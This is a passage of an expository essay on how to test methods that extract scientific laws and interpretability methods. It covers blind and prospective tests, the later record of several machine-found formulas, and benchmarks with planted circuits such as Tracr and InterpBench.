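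The explanation comes from an old result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate. If many items in a sample occur only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. A model that has learned this well will give more probability to statements it has never seen, and these include both undiscovered truths and falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the plausible ones the frontier. Suppose that, given the training data, every frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true, and that γ is the average probability for the ones the model proposes. Then

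expected discoveries / expected false proposals = γ / (1 − γ)

which must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement is equally likely to be true or false, the model should make one false proposal for each discovery.

Here γ is the predictive value of the model's frontier proposals. In its most favorable case, the invented method proposed 18 right formulas and 26 wrong ones per 100 new datasets, so γ is 18/44, or 0.41, and the ratio of right to wrong proposals is 18/26, or 0.69. If the data make even the best candidate only 80% likely, no method can average more than four discoveries per false proposal, and only new data can raise that limit. The result follows from the definitions, so it must hold, but it is hard to use because, according to Uzunoglu and colleagues, α and β are difficult to estimate.

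Their experiments agree with the theory where they expected it to apply. On unseen materials from the same copy of the database, discoveries and false proposals rose together. On the later materials, false proposals fell as discoveries rose. But in that test 98% to 99% of the models' answers were formulas absent from training, whatever the training mix, so an extra right answer had to replace a wrong one. A formula counted as false because it differs from the recorded one might also be a real material with the required properties.

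The questions in this study also gave away part of the answer, which a date cutoff on the training data can't prevent. They included the atomic positions of the material the model had to name, which nobody would have for a material that hasn't been made. When the model received only the list of elements, its score fell from 28% to 14%.

### Hiding the answer from the people

A blind test protects against the people as well as the method. The best-known example comes from the successors to Weber's bars, the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy. By 2010, hundreds of physicists had spent years looking for gravitational waves without finding any, and they had good reason to worry about both wishful thinking and excessive caution. They tested themselves like this:

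1. Everyone agreed that a few colleagues might secretly add false signals to the data, or might add none.
2. Those colleagues pushed the detectors' mirrors in the pattern that a passing wave would produce, and sealed a record of what they had done.
3. Everyone else analyzed the data as usual and decided whether they had made a discovery.
4. Only then did they open the envelope.

On September 16, 2010, the detectors registered what looked like two dense objects spiraling together in the direction of Canis Major, so the physicists nicknamed the signal the Big Dog. They spent six months analyzing it, estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted as a test.

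Unlike Weber, who knew when his calibration pulses would arrive, the LIGO and Virgo analysts did not know when to expect a test signal. Their test therefore covered the whole process, including the decision to claim a discovery. Because the envelope might have been empty, a false claim could also count against them.

The exercise also gave them practice. They had found an earlier false signal, planted in 2007, but judged the evidence too weak to claim a detection. By 2011 they had settled many arguments about how to estimate the chance of a false alarm. When a strong signal arrived in September 2015, one of their first questions was whether anyone had planted it. Nobody had, and they announced the first detection of gravitational waves five months later.

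Even a blind test needs a good surrogate. The analysts' colleagues calculated the false signal from general relativity, so finding it showed that they could detect the waves physicists expected. The analysts might still have missed an unexpected kind of wave. Testing a method on a hidden altered law has the same weakness, because a tester had to think of the law's form.

Cui did the opposite with language models, secretly replacing some experimental results with plausible false ones. Cui counted a false result as caught if the model immediately asked to repeat the study. When models were shown the false results on their own and asked whether they were valid, many did no better than guessing. In the middle of an investigation, they could catch an even smaller share. People who run a law-extraction method could also secretly corrupt a dataset to see whether the method still returns a formula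 with high confidence.

### Contests with sealed answers

One blind test of a method detects one hidden signal. The CASP contests (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have run blind tests on dozens of proteins at a time, every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids was a famous unsolved problem. Each contest works like this:

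1. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give the organizers its sequence and hold back the shape.
2. The organizers publish the sequence. Research teams have a few days or weeks to submit up to five predictions, and they must say which one they think is best.
3. Assessors who don't know which team made which prediction compare them with the measured shape, using a scale from 0 to 100.
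4. The organizers publish everyone's scores.

This stops teams from adjusting a program until it gives the right shape, because they haven't seen the shape. It also stops them from leaving out failures. Each team has to name its best prediction, so a program gets limited credit for including a good one somewhere in its list.

Before CASP, researchers mostly tested programs on proteins whose shapes they could look up, and the early contests showed that many programs did much worse on proteins whose shapes were not yet public. The contests also showed how little progress was being made, as the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 or lower for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised them to nearly 60 in 2018, and a new version reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 on all of them in 2020. A score above 90 means a prediction is about as accurate as a laboratory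 measurement. Biologists accepted the result quickly, which they would have been unlikely to do if DeepMind had chosen the test proteins itself.

CASP still has the same kind of selection problem as tests on known laws. It uses proteins whose shapes could be measured, so a high score is little evidence of how well a method handles proteins that don't settle into a single shape.

A similar contest for scientific laws would be hard to run. Laboratories work out thousands of protein shapes a year and can set aside a few dozen as tests, but scientists don't have a steady stream of new, undisputed laws that they haven't published. ERBench's secret test formulas are a substitute, though they lack the difficulties of real data.

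Single unpublished findings are easier to obtain. Microbiologists at Imperial College London gave Google's AI co-scientist background on how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it proposed the explanation they had reached in unpublished experiments. The result was impressive, but critics noted that one of the team's earlier papers, which the system could use, already contained an important part of the answer. An unpublished conclusion may rest on published clues, and the people who choose the question know which clues matter.

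### Asking before anyone knows

The 2020 CASP contest included a protein whose shape Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Germany had tried for ten years to work out from X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, the laboratory succeeded in about half an hour. Nobody knew the shape when AlphaFold made its prediction, so nobody could have leaked it or steered the program toward it.

This was a prospective test. For a law-extraction method, it would go as follows:

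1. The method runs on a dataset that nobody can explain, and its makers publish the formula with a date.
2. They find measurements that nobody has made, where the formula disagrees with the best existing alternative, and write down what it predicts and how large an error would count as failure.
3. Another group takes the measurements.
4. The makers report every formula that they published, whether it passed, failed or is still waiting.

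A prospective test rules out recall, leaks and steering. It is also the most direct way to measure whether a method can be trusted on unknown laws, because the share of published formulas that turn out to be right is the method's predictive value on the kind of dataset people use it for. Nobody has to guess what share of new datasets contain a law or how hard unknown laws are to find.

A single successful prediction does not show that a method is reliable. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet should be. Johann Galle searched from Berlin and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier's estimate of its distance from the Sun, which started from Bode's law, was about 20% too large. Thirteen years later he applied the same reasoning to Mercury's orbit and predicted another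 planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

A wrong formula can also pass these tests, as Wien's radiation formula did for several years. If a method's developers choose which formulas to test, the results apply only to those formulas.

### Whether it matters which came first

Most people feel that a formula deserves more credit for predicting a measurement than for fitting one that already existed. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that overfitting explains why. Overfitting means matching the noise in the data as well as the pattern. When a theory is built from all the data, a good fit does not reveal whether it is overfitted. But if a theory built from half the data correctly predicts the other half, it is probably not overfitted, because the noise in the second half could not have influenced it.

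The case against giving successful predictions special weight is that evidence supports a theory because of the content of each, which doesn't change with the date. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both held roughly this view. If two people propose the same formula and only one of them has already seen the measurements, it would be strange for the formula to be more probable coming from the other. Physicists have often been convinced by old evidence. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right amount, and his theory had no adjustable number he could have used to force the agreement.

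The two positions are closer than they look. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting old data is flawed only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If someone can show that they balanced fit against complexity, prediction can lose its advantage. Whether the formula or the data came first then matters as a clue to how people found the formula, which is useful when readers can't see the process themselves.

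For example, suppose a program tries a million formulas, one of which is right, and each wrong one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting the existing data by luck. About 10 wrong formulas will fit, along with the right one, so a formula picked at random from those that fit has a 1 in 11 chance of being right, or 9%. If that formula then correctly predicts a new measurement, which a wrong formula would do 5% of the time, its chance of being right rises to 1/(1 + 10 × 0.05), or 67%.

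The new measurement is far weaker evidence than the old data, but it helps because the search used the old data to choose the formula. If somebody had proposed this one formula without searching, the old data would have been very strong evidence for it, regardless of when they were collected. So a user who knows how many formulas a program tried can correct for the search without waiting to test a prediction. This may be possible with PySR, at least roughly. But nobody knows how many formulas a language model's training has in effect already compared with the published data, so an advance prediction is much safer in that case.

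### A protocol

The makers of the invented method could combine the designs without a large budget. They need at least one person outside the team who is willing to keep a secret.

1. **Freeze the method.** Fix one version of the program, with its permitted operations, its settings, its time limit and its rule for choosing a formula from the list. If it uses a language model, record the exact version and the date its training data end.
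2. **Separate the answer-holder.** The outsider chooses a mixture of altered laws and controls, prepares the data, and keeps the number of each secret. The outsider writes the problem descriptions too, then asks someone who doesn't know the answers to read them for hints.
3. **Fix the marking.** Before the first run, write down what counts as the right formula, how close the constants must be, and whether the method may return "no law". Give the marking to someone who can't tell which program produced which formula.
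4. **Count every run.** Run the method once on each case and keep every output, including crashes. If the makers find a bug and start again, they report both rounds and ask the outsider for new cases.
5. **Open the answers, then go on to real data.** After the sealed round, run the same frozen version on unexplained datasets and publish the formulas with their predictions.

The makers also have to decide how many cases to use. If a method succeeds on all n cases, the usual lower bound on its true success rate is the rate r at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

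rⁿ = 0.05

| Successes without a failure | The true rate is probably above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Each of these is a one-sided 95% bound that applies only to cases like those in the test. Failures lower the bound quickly. The invented method's 18 out of 20 supports a rate above about 72%, slightly lower than 10 out of 10 would support.

The prospective round takes longer because many formulas must be checked to estimate the method's predictive value precisely. If the makers publish 10 formulas for unexplained datasets and 4 turn out to be right, the 95% interval for that value runs from 12% to 74%. With 40 right out of 100, it runs from 30% to 50%.

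## Checking what became of the new laws

A prospective test begun today would take years to finish, but researchers have been publishing new formulas from law-extraction methods since at least 2018. The later record of those formulas is the most direct evidence on whether success with known laws carries over to unknown ones, but a formula counts only if the method that produced it had also recovered a known law.

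Four levels describe how well a new formula has done:

1. It fits new data, which played no part in finding it.
2. Another team has replicated it independently.
3. Theory explains it.
4. Other researchers use it.

A formula can reach some of these levels and still be wrong, as Bode's law did before the discovery of Neptune.

### Which methods did both

Two of six well-known proposals meet the condition. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) recovered the forces between simulated particles and then extracted a formula for the density of dark matter. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) recovered the rule for electric charge in a simulated dusty plasma, a gas of ions and electrons with tiny grains floating in it. It found a different rule in real dusty plasmas.

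The other four make their case in other ways:

- Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning*, looked for a better way to estimate the masses of galaxy clusters. They built the known law into the search and asked only for a correction to it.
- Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, found a number that predicts which compounds form perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells and catalysts. They support it with its accuracy on known compounds.
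- *Symbolic Regression Discovery of New Perovskite Catalysts* (2019) proposes a ratio of two geometric factors, μ/t, that predicts how well a perovskite helps to release oxygen from water. The argument for it is that it predicts activity better than older measures.
- Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, derived an equation for cloud cover from detailed weather simulations, and chose it for its balance of accuracy and simplicity.

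Whether to exclude the cluster formula depends on what counts as the method. Wadekar and colleagues used PySR, which has recovered many known laws. But they first used a random forest, a different kind of program, to pick the variables for PySR, and their paper reports no test of whether the two together can rediscover known laws.

The two cases that qualify look like this:

| | Dark matter | Dusty plasma |
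|---|---|---|
| Source | Cranmer and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
| Known law recovered | 6 of 8 simulated force laws | Charge grows as mass to the power 1/3 (the method gave 0.31) |
| New result | A formula for how dense the matter around a halo is | Powers from 0.30 to 0.80, and a screening length that depends on grain size |
| Main test | Halos in the densest surroundings, from the same simulation | A simulation without the new effects |
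| Standing | Open; interpretation left to a later study | Open; no explanation yet for the charge result |

### A dark-matter formula tested inside one simulation

Dark matter makes up about 85% of all matter, and it forms clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues wanted a formula that uses the masses and positions of neighboring halos to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is.

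Their network resembles the one that Lemos and colleagues later applied to the solar system, but for each pair of objects it computes a list of 100 numbers instead of a force. A penalty during training pushes most of these numbers toward zero. In simulations of particles that attract or repel one another, the few numbers that stayed well away from zero were usually combinations of the components of the true force, although the network was never given the forces. A search program then found a formula for one of these numbers.

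The version with the penalty recovered 6 of 8 force laws and failed on electric charges in both two and three dimensions. Another version recovered all 8, but the experimenters had cut its list to two or three numbers to match the force's dimensions, which they knew. Nobody knew the right list length for dark matter, so Cranmer and colleagues used the version with the penalty. Its 6 out of 8 gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 35% to 97%. This is slightly generous, since the count leaves out two other forces that they simulated.

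For dark matter the network kept just one of the 100 numbers. The resulting formula has seven fitted constants:

density excess = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

Here M is the halo's own mass, and e is a sum over its neighbors, each of which contributes (C₄ + its mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × its distance)^C₇). The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simple formula the researchers designed by hand.

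They then hid the fifth of the halos with the densest surroundings and repeated the whole procedure on the rest, which produced an equation of the same form. The formula did well on the hidden data, with an error of 0.089 compared with 0.142 for the network it came from.

However, the hidden halos came from the same simulation as the others, at the same moment in its history. A formula can describe one simulated universe accurately and fail in another with a different amount of dark matter. Cranmer and colleagues call the result a new law in their conclusion, but they say some of its features are unclear and leave detailed interpretation to a future study.

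The constants suggest that the new formula is closer to the old one than it looks. The fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbor's weight stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. If d is the distance at which a neighbor has half its full weight, a neighbor at 0.8d has 99% of its full weight and one at 1.2d has about 2%. The new formula therefore does nearly the same thing as the hand-designed one, which adds up everything within a fixed radius. The improvement probably comes from the choice of radius and from the way the halo's own mass enters. The old formula multiplies the sum by a quantity that grows with this mass, while the new one divides by such a quantity.

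### Forces in a dusty plasma

The grains in a dusty plasma pick up electrons and repel one another. In the laboratory they hover above an electrode, where a camera can follow each one. Yu and colleagues at Emory University tracked 9 to 18 plastic spheres in each of five experiments. They trained three neural networks together, one for the force between two grains, one for the forces from the surroundings and one for drag. Only Newton's second law linked the networks, and their combined output predicted the grains' horizontal accelerations almost perfectly on parts of the recordings not used in training.

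An accurate total does not show that each network has learned the right part of it. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated each grain's mass from the drag and again from the forces between grains, and the two values agreed well. They then fitted the first network's output with the standard formula for a screened electric force, in which the repulsion weakens quickly beyond a distance called the screening length. So the method produced a network, and the researchers supplied the form of the law.

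The fits contradicted two standard assumptions. In the standard theory, grains at the same height are small spheres with the same voltage, so a grain's charge is proportional to its diameter, and therefore to its mass to the power 1/3. In the five experiments, the fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. If one grain is four times as heavy as another, a power of 1/3 gives it 1.6 times the charge, and a power of 0.80 gives it 3 times. In theory, the screening length also depends only on the plasma, but in the fits it varied almost threefold between pairs of grains and was longer for larger grains.

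The method might have produced these effects itself, so Yu and colleagues tested it on 15 simulated grains in a plasma where the standard assumptions held exactly. They used a single screening length of 0.8 mm and added errors like the camera's. The method returned a power of 0.31 and screening lengths between 0.48 and 0.52 mm, which are 35% to 40% too short. Yu and colleagues attributed the shortfall to ions that gather beneath each grain, but the lengths hardly varied with grain size.

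This test is better than most rediscovery tests because it is also a control. The simulation followed the standard law, with none of the claimed departures from it, so a method that tended to invent such departures would probably have reported some there.

The measured power changed with gas pressure, but the simulated grains moved under a single set of conditions, so the test on them could still have missed an error that grows with pressure. The trend in the measured power also rests on measurements at only three pressures. Yu and colleagues point out that the screened-force formula fits the network's output imperfectly, which makes any quantity they get from the fit harder to interpret.

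The finding that larger grains have longer screening lengths agrees with an earlier experiment on vibrating grains, and the ions beneath the grains are a plausible cause. The charge finding still has no explanation. Because the effect depends on pressure, collisions between ions and gas atoms would be a natural cause, but in theory they should push the power below 1/3 instead of above it.

The same laboratory has since built on the learned forces, citing them in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of why small clusters of grains suddenly melt and then settle again. One grain can push another harder than it is pushed back. Simulations with such unequal forces reproduced the melting and settling, while added random noise alone did not. This supports the unequal forces, which physicists had already measured, but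 it does not test the charge result, because the grains were nearly identical in mass.

### Formulas whose constants have to change

"Law" can mean a compact empirical formula, which has to fit within some range and whose constants people expect to refit in a new setting, or a general law, which has to hold everywhere with the same constants, as Newton's law of gravitation does with G. New data that fit a formula only after its constants are changed can therefore support it as an empirical formula and refute it as a general law.

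The cluster formula shows the difference. Hot gas in a galaxy cluster slightly distorts the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers measure the distortion, Y, and estimate the cluster's mass from M ∝ Y^(3/5). Wadekar and colleagues searched for a correction using simulated clusters, about 200 of them in the mass range they cared about most, and found

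M ∝ Y^(3/5) × (1 − A × c)

where c is the share of the cluster's gas that lies within half its radius. With A at 0.4, this reduced the scatter in the estimated masses by 20% to 30% for large clusters. There is a sensible reason for it. Cooling gas and outbursts from black holes make the centers of clusters erratic, and the correction gives the center less weight. Leaving the centers out of the calculation altogether reduced the scatter by a similar amount.

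Wadekar and colleagues also tried the formula on two other sets of simulations, which vary the strength of these processes. It did better than the old law in both, but in one set the best value of A was 0.8. Suppose two clusters have the same Y, but c is 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The formula's mass estimate for the first cluster is 11% higher than for the second if A is 0.4, and 31% higher if A is 0.8. Nobody knows which simulation is closer to the real universe, so astronomers would have to fit A to real clusters whose masses they know from another method.

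The form of the correction therefore held up but its constant did not, which is a reasonable result for an empirical formula. The tests have not yet included real clusters. Telescopes see only a cluster's two-dimensional projection on the sky, whereas Wadekar and colleagues used three-dimensional data and left projection to later work. In a follow-up on smaller groups of galaxies, *The SZ flux-mass (Y-M) relation at low halo masses* (2022), they found a different formula that also uses the mass of the stars. A retest should also compare the formula with a better mass estimate than Y alone. *Mass Proxy Quality of Massive Halo Properties* (2025) compares several ways of estimating mass in two simulations, and in both, gas mass alone did better than Y for the largest clusters.

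The cloud equation was meant for retuning from the start. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to show single clouds, so they need a formula for how much of each cell is cloudy. Grundner and colleagues built theirs from humidity, temperature, the change in humidity with height, and the amounts of cloud water and ice. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025) describes what happened when researchers put it into a working climate model, ICON, and tuned its ten constants automatically. As the title indicates, errors in cloud cover fell. One part of the equation is

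−1 / (water/a₈ + ice/a₉ + ε)

With ε tuned to 0.615, this subtracts about 1.6 in air with no cloud water or ice, which is more than the cloud cover of a completely overcast cell. It subtracts less as water or ice builds up. That is physically reasonable, but no theory predicts the value 0.615.

The perovskite formulas have attracted the most outside work. The tolerance factor of Bartel and colleagues correctly sorted 92% of 576 compounds into perovskites and others. It also correctly classified 91% of 1,034 compounds outside that set, but these were all known perovskites, so the 91% is only a recovery rate. A rule that called everything a perovskite would have scored 100%. Bartel and colleagues then ranked 23,314 new compounds by their probability of being stable. How many of these really are perovskites also depends on how often the factor mistakes other compounds for perovskites.

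Other researchers have used the factor and revised it. *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials* (2026) covers compounds of sulfur and similar elements, none of which were among the 576. It borrows the idea of turning the factor into a probability, compares several existing factors, and derives a new one with the same algorithm.

Researchers have reanalyzed the catalyst formula more than they have tested it with new measurements. According to *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025), which applies another method to the same data, the dataset contains only 18 catalysts. Xian, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Neural Network-Guided Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Descriptor Discovery in Perovskite Catalysts*, reproduced μ/t from a small dataset and improved on it. They then expanded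 the candidate features from 7 to 164 and found that an electronic property was important too. A long list of features is risky with so few catalysts, because one or two of 164 random, unrelated features would be expected to correlate by luck with the activity of 18 catalysts at 0.6 or stronger.

### The count

The table grades all six on the four levels. "Not shown" marks missing evidence, which is neither a success nor a failure.

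| New result | Fits new data | Replicated independently | Explained by theory | Used by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter, Cranmer and colleagues | Yes, within one simulation | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |
| Dusty plasma, Yu and colleagues | Forces yes, charge rule not shown | Charge rule not shown; an earlier experiment agrees on screening | Screening partly, charge rule no | By the same laboratory |
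| Cluster mass, Wadekar and colleagues | Yes, in other simulations, one after refitting | Not shown | Largely | Not shown |
| Tolerance factor, Bartel and colleagues | Yes, on known perovskites | Not shown | Not derived from theory | Yes, and revised |
| Catalyst ratio, *Symbolic Regression Discovery of New Perovskite Catalysts* | The title reports new catalysts | Reproduced in a reanalysis | Not derived from theory | Yes, as a starting point |
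| Cloud cover, Grundner and colleagues | Yes, after retuning | Not shown | Not derived from theory | In a climate model |

Two of the six proposals came from a method that had also recovered known laws. Neither has a demonstrated independent replication of its main new result, so both, one or neither could turn out to be right. Even if both did, the 95% lower bound on the success rate, calculated as for the sealed tests, would be only √0.05, or 22%.

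Untested formulas cause the same problem in a larger set. Suppose the makers of the invented method have published 10 new formulas, and other people have retested 3 of them and found 2 to be right. The true share of right formulas is then between 20%, if the 7 untested ones are all wrong, and 90%, if they are all right. Earlier calculations for this method gave a predictive value of 41% if one new dataset in five contains a law and 84% if four in five do. Both values fall within that range, so the record isn't enough to distinguish the two situations. The share among the retested formulas, 2 out of 3 or 67%, is probably too high an estimate for all 10, since people tend to retest promising formulas.

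The six are not a random sample either. People remember them because they attracted attention, and formulas that fail quietly are seldom published. They are also far from the whole population, since Wadekar and colleagues list seven kinds of astrophysical problem to which researchers had applied symbolic regression by 2022. The six can show that these methods sometimes produce a formula worth using or checking, and that such formulas tend to fall short by needing new constants or by never leaving the simulation they came from.

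The most widely used formulas came from papers that did not rely on rediscovery tests. This is more likely because the formulas are easy to check than because rediscovery tests are unhelpful. Anyone can calculate a tolerance factor from published properties of the elements, while checking how a grain's charge depends on its mass takes a plasma chamber and a fast camera.

### Too little time, or only more rediscovery

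Supporters of these methods can say that it's too early to judge. Even with Wien's radiation formula, physicists took four years to find the error. The dusty-plasma result is about three years old and needs new experiments. The cluster formula was designed for large sky surveys that were only beginning when it was published.

This defense is weaker for the dark-matter formula, which is six years old. Its simulation came from an open collection, so retesting the formula on another simulation would take some computer time but no new observations. A shortage of time therefore does not explain why the formula would be tested on only one simulation.

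A more skeptical view is that rediscovery mostly leads to more rediscovery. In a recent example, *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, Howe, Matthews and colleagues (2026) use SINDy, in which the user lists possible terms for an equation and the program repeatedly fits them and drops those with small coefficients. They tested it on simulations of two grains that repel each other by the standard screened force, and discuss how it might work on real data. The Emory group had already applied its own method to real grains by then. AI-Newton's results were also all known physics.

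Yet Howe and colleagues have a good reason to start with a known force. They are interested in an experiment on the International Space Station in which grains line up in strings. An existing formula for the force predicted the structures in an earlier space experiment well but did less well in this one. The force there is still unknown, so it makes sense to test the method on a known force first. Their paper does not go beyond known laws, but they list cases in which other researchers have used SINDy to get new simplified models of plasmas, including one for flows in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

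Both views leave out part of the reason only two cases qualify. Researchers who introduce a method tend to test it on known laws, because the data are easy to make and the answer is easy to grade. Researchers who need a formula for clouds or catalysts tend to skip that test and judge the formula by how well it works. Few papers do both, so there are hardly any records linking a rediscovery score to later success. Testing the dark-matter formula on a second simulation would help fill that gap, as would measuring the charges of grains at several pressures in another laboratory. Recovering more known force laws would not fill it.

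## Testing interpretability methods on networks with a known mechanism

Lemos and colleagues found Newton's law by examining the part of a trained network that computed forces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine networks to learn how they produce their answers, even when the answers have nothing to do with a law of nature. They test their methods on networks whose workings they already know, then apply those methods to networks that nobody understands. Like people who test law-extraction methods, they therefore have to assume that the unknown case is like the known ones.

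Many of these methods look for a circuit, which is a set of connected parts of a network that together perform a particular task. Each part takes the output of earlier parts and adds its own result. In a language model, the parts include attention heads, which move information from one word to another. In one popular task, indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John met, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task consists of the parts and connections responsible for choosing that name.

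A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behavior by itself. To measure this, researchers ablate every part outside the circuit, which means replacing its output with zero, with an average, or with the value it would have on a different sentence. They then measure how strongly the network still prefers the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

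f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the strength of the preference, N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the preference is 5 for the whole network, 4 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated (invented numbers), the faithfulness is 3/4.

Faithfulness plays roughly the same role for a circuit as fit does for a formula. Researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer, and a wrong circuit may score well. To test whether a method finds the right circuit, they need a network whose circuit they already know.

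### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because they have many ways of analyzing brain recordings but no fully understood brain to test them on. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the standard methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a simulation could run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and the start of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviors.

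Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its registers, which are small stores for numbers, or does arithmetic on them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A good method should have led toward this description. Here is what the methods produced:

| Method | What it found | What the chip does |
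|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, though some groups match real jobs, such as storing a state |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that stop only one game | These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that have no special link to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
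| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | The registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

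The experiment that disabled transistors resembles the way people look for circuits in neural networks. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Someone who didn't know the chip might have concluded that the 186 transistors in the table were each specialized for one game.

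The methods missed nearly everything that matters about the chip and suggested things that are false. Engineers could identify the false suggestions because they know what every part of the chip does.

Jonas and Kording admit that a brain differs from a chip in many ways. For example, a brain is noisier, does far more in parallel, and evolved. They also think their results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, since starting a game involves many operations at once. But most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. So, unlike in the Argonne neutrino test, the failure here is very informative, while a success would have been weak evidence that the methods work on brains.

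### Programs compiled into a network

Interpretability researchers can build their own equivalent of the chip by deliberately putting a mechanism into a network and checking a method against it. Such a mechanism is called a planted ground truth. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. They compare interpretability research without such networks to developing a microscope lens with no familiar shapes to look at. Hacking's lettered grid provides those shapes for real microscopes.

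The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do. Tracr then works as follows:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It turns each operation that works on one position in the text into a small block of neurons, and each operation that moves information between positions into an attention head.
3. It arranges these pieces in layers and writes out the weights.

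For example, one program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a block of neurons marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. For the letters x, a, c, x, the network outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. We know how this network works because it was compiled from the program instead of trained.

Compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, whereas researchers think trained networks pack many features into fewer dimensions, which they call superposition. A tool that only listed the parts with nonzero weights might do well on a compiled network but would be useless on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues therefore say researchers should treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. They add that some methods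 might depend on properties that only trained networks have, so a method that fails on compiled networks could still work on trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The network that counts x's shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The average similarity between them was about 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The original network had a separate slot for each possible destination of a number, while the compressed network seemed to store the destination as a single quantity. The compiler's description was therefore no longer exact for the compressed network, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

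### Networks trained to follow a given circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train a network while keeping control of its mechanism. They start with a known circuit, usually a compiled Tracr program, and assign each of its parts to a part of a new, larger network. They then train the new network to do three things:

- It must give the right answers.
- When they replace the value of a circuit part with the value it would have on another input, and do the same to its counterpart in the new network, the two must still give the same answer.
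- When they do this to a part of the new network that has no counterpart in the circuit, its answer must not change.

An earlier version of this technique left out the last requirement, and parts outside the circuit sometimes contributed to the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until the networks passed every test of this kind on held-out data. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the Mary and John task.

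The last requirement also provides negative controls, which most rediscovery tests lack. Every part outside the circuit is known not to be involved, so a tool that identifies one as involved has produced a false positive.

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on their networks, including ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues had published in 2023. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing when the latter selected whole parts of the network instead of connections (p ≈ 0.0004). Conmy and colleagues had compared the two methods on other networks, with much less clear results. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version was a strong rival to ACDC. A benchmark with known answers can therefore settle comparisons that other networks leave unresolved.

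The weights of these networks are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are. But each network is small and performs one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The parts outside the known mechanism are inert only because Gupta and colleagues trained them to be. Nobody trains ordinary language models this way, and several parts of such a model may share a job or back one another up.

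### Circuits that people had already worked out

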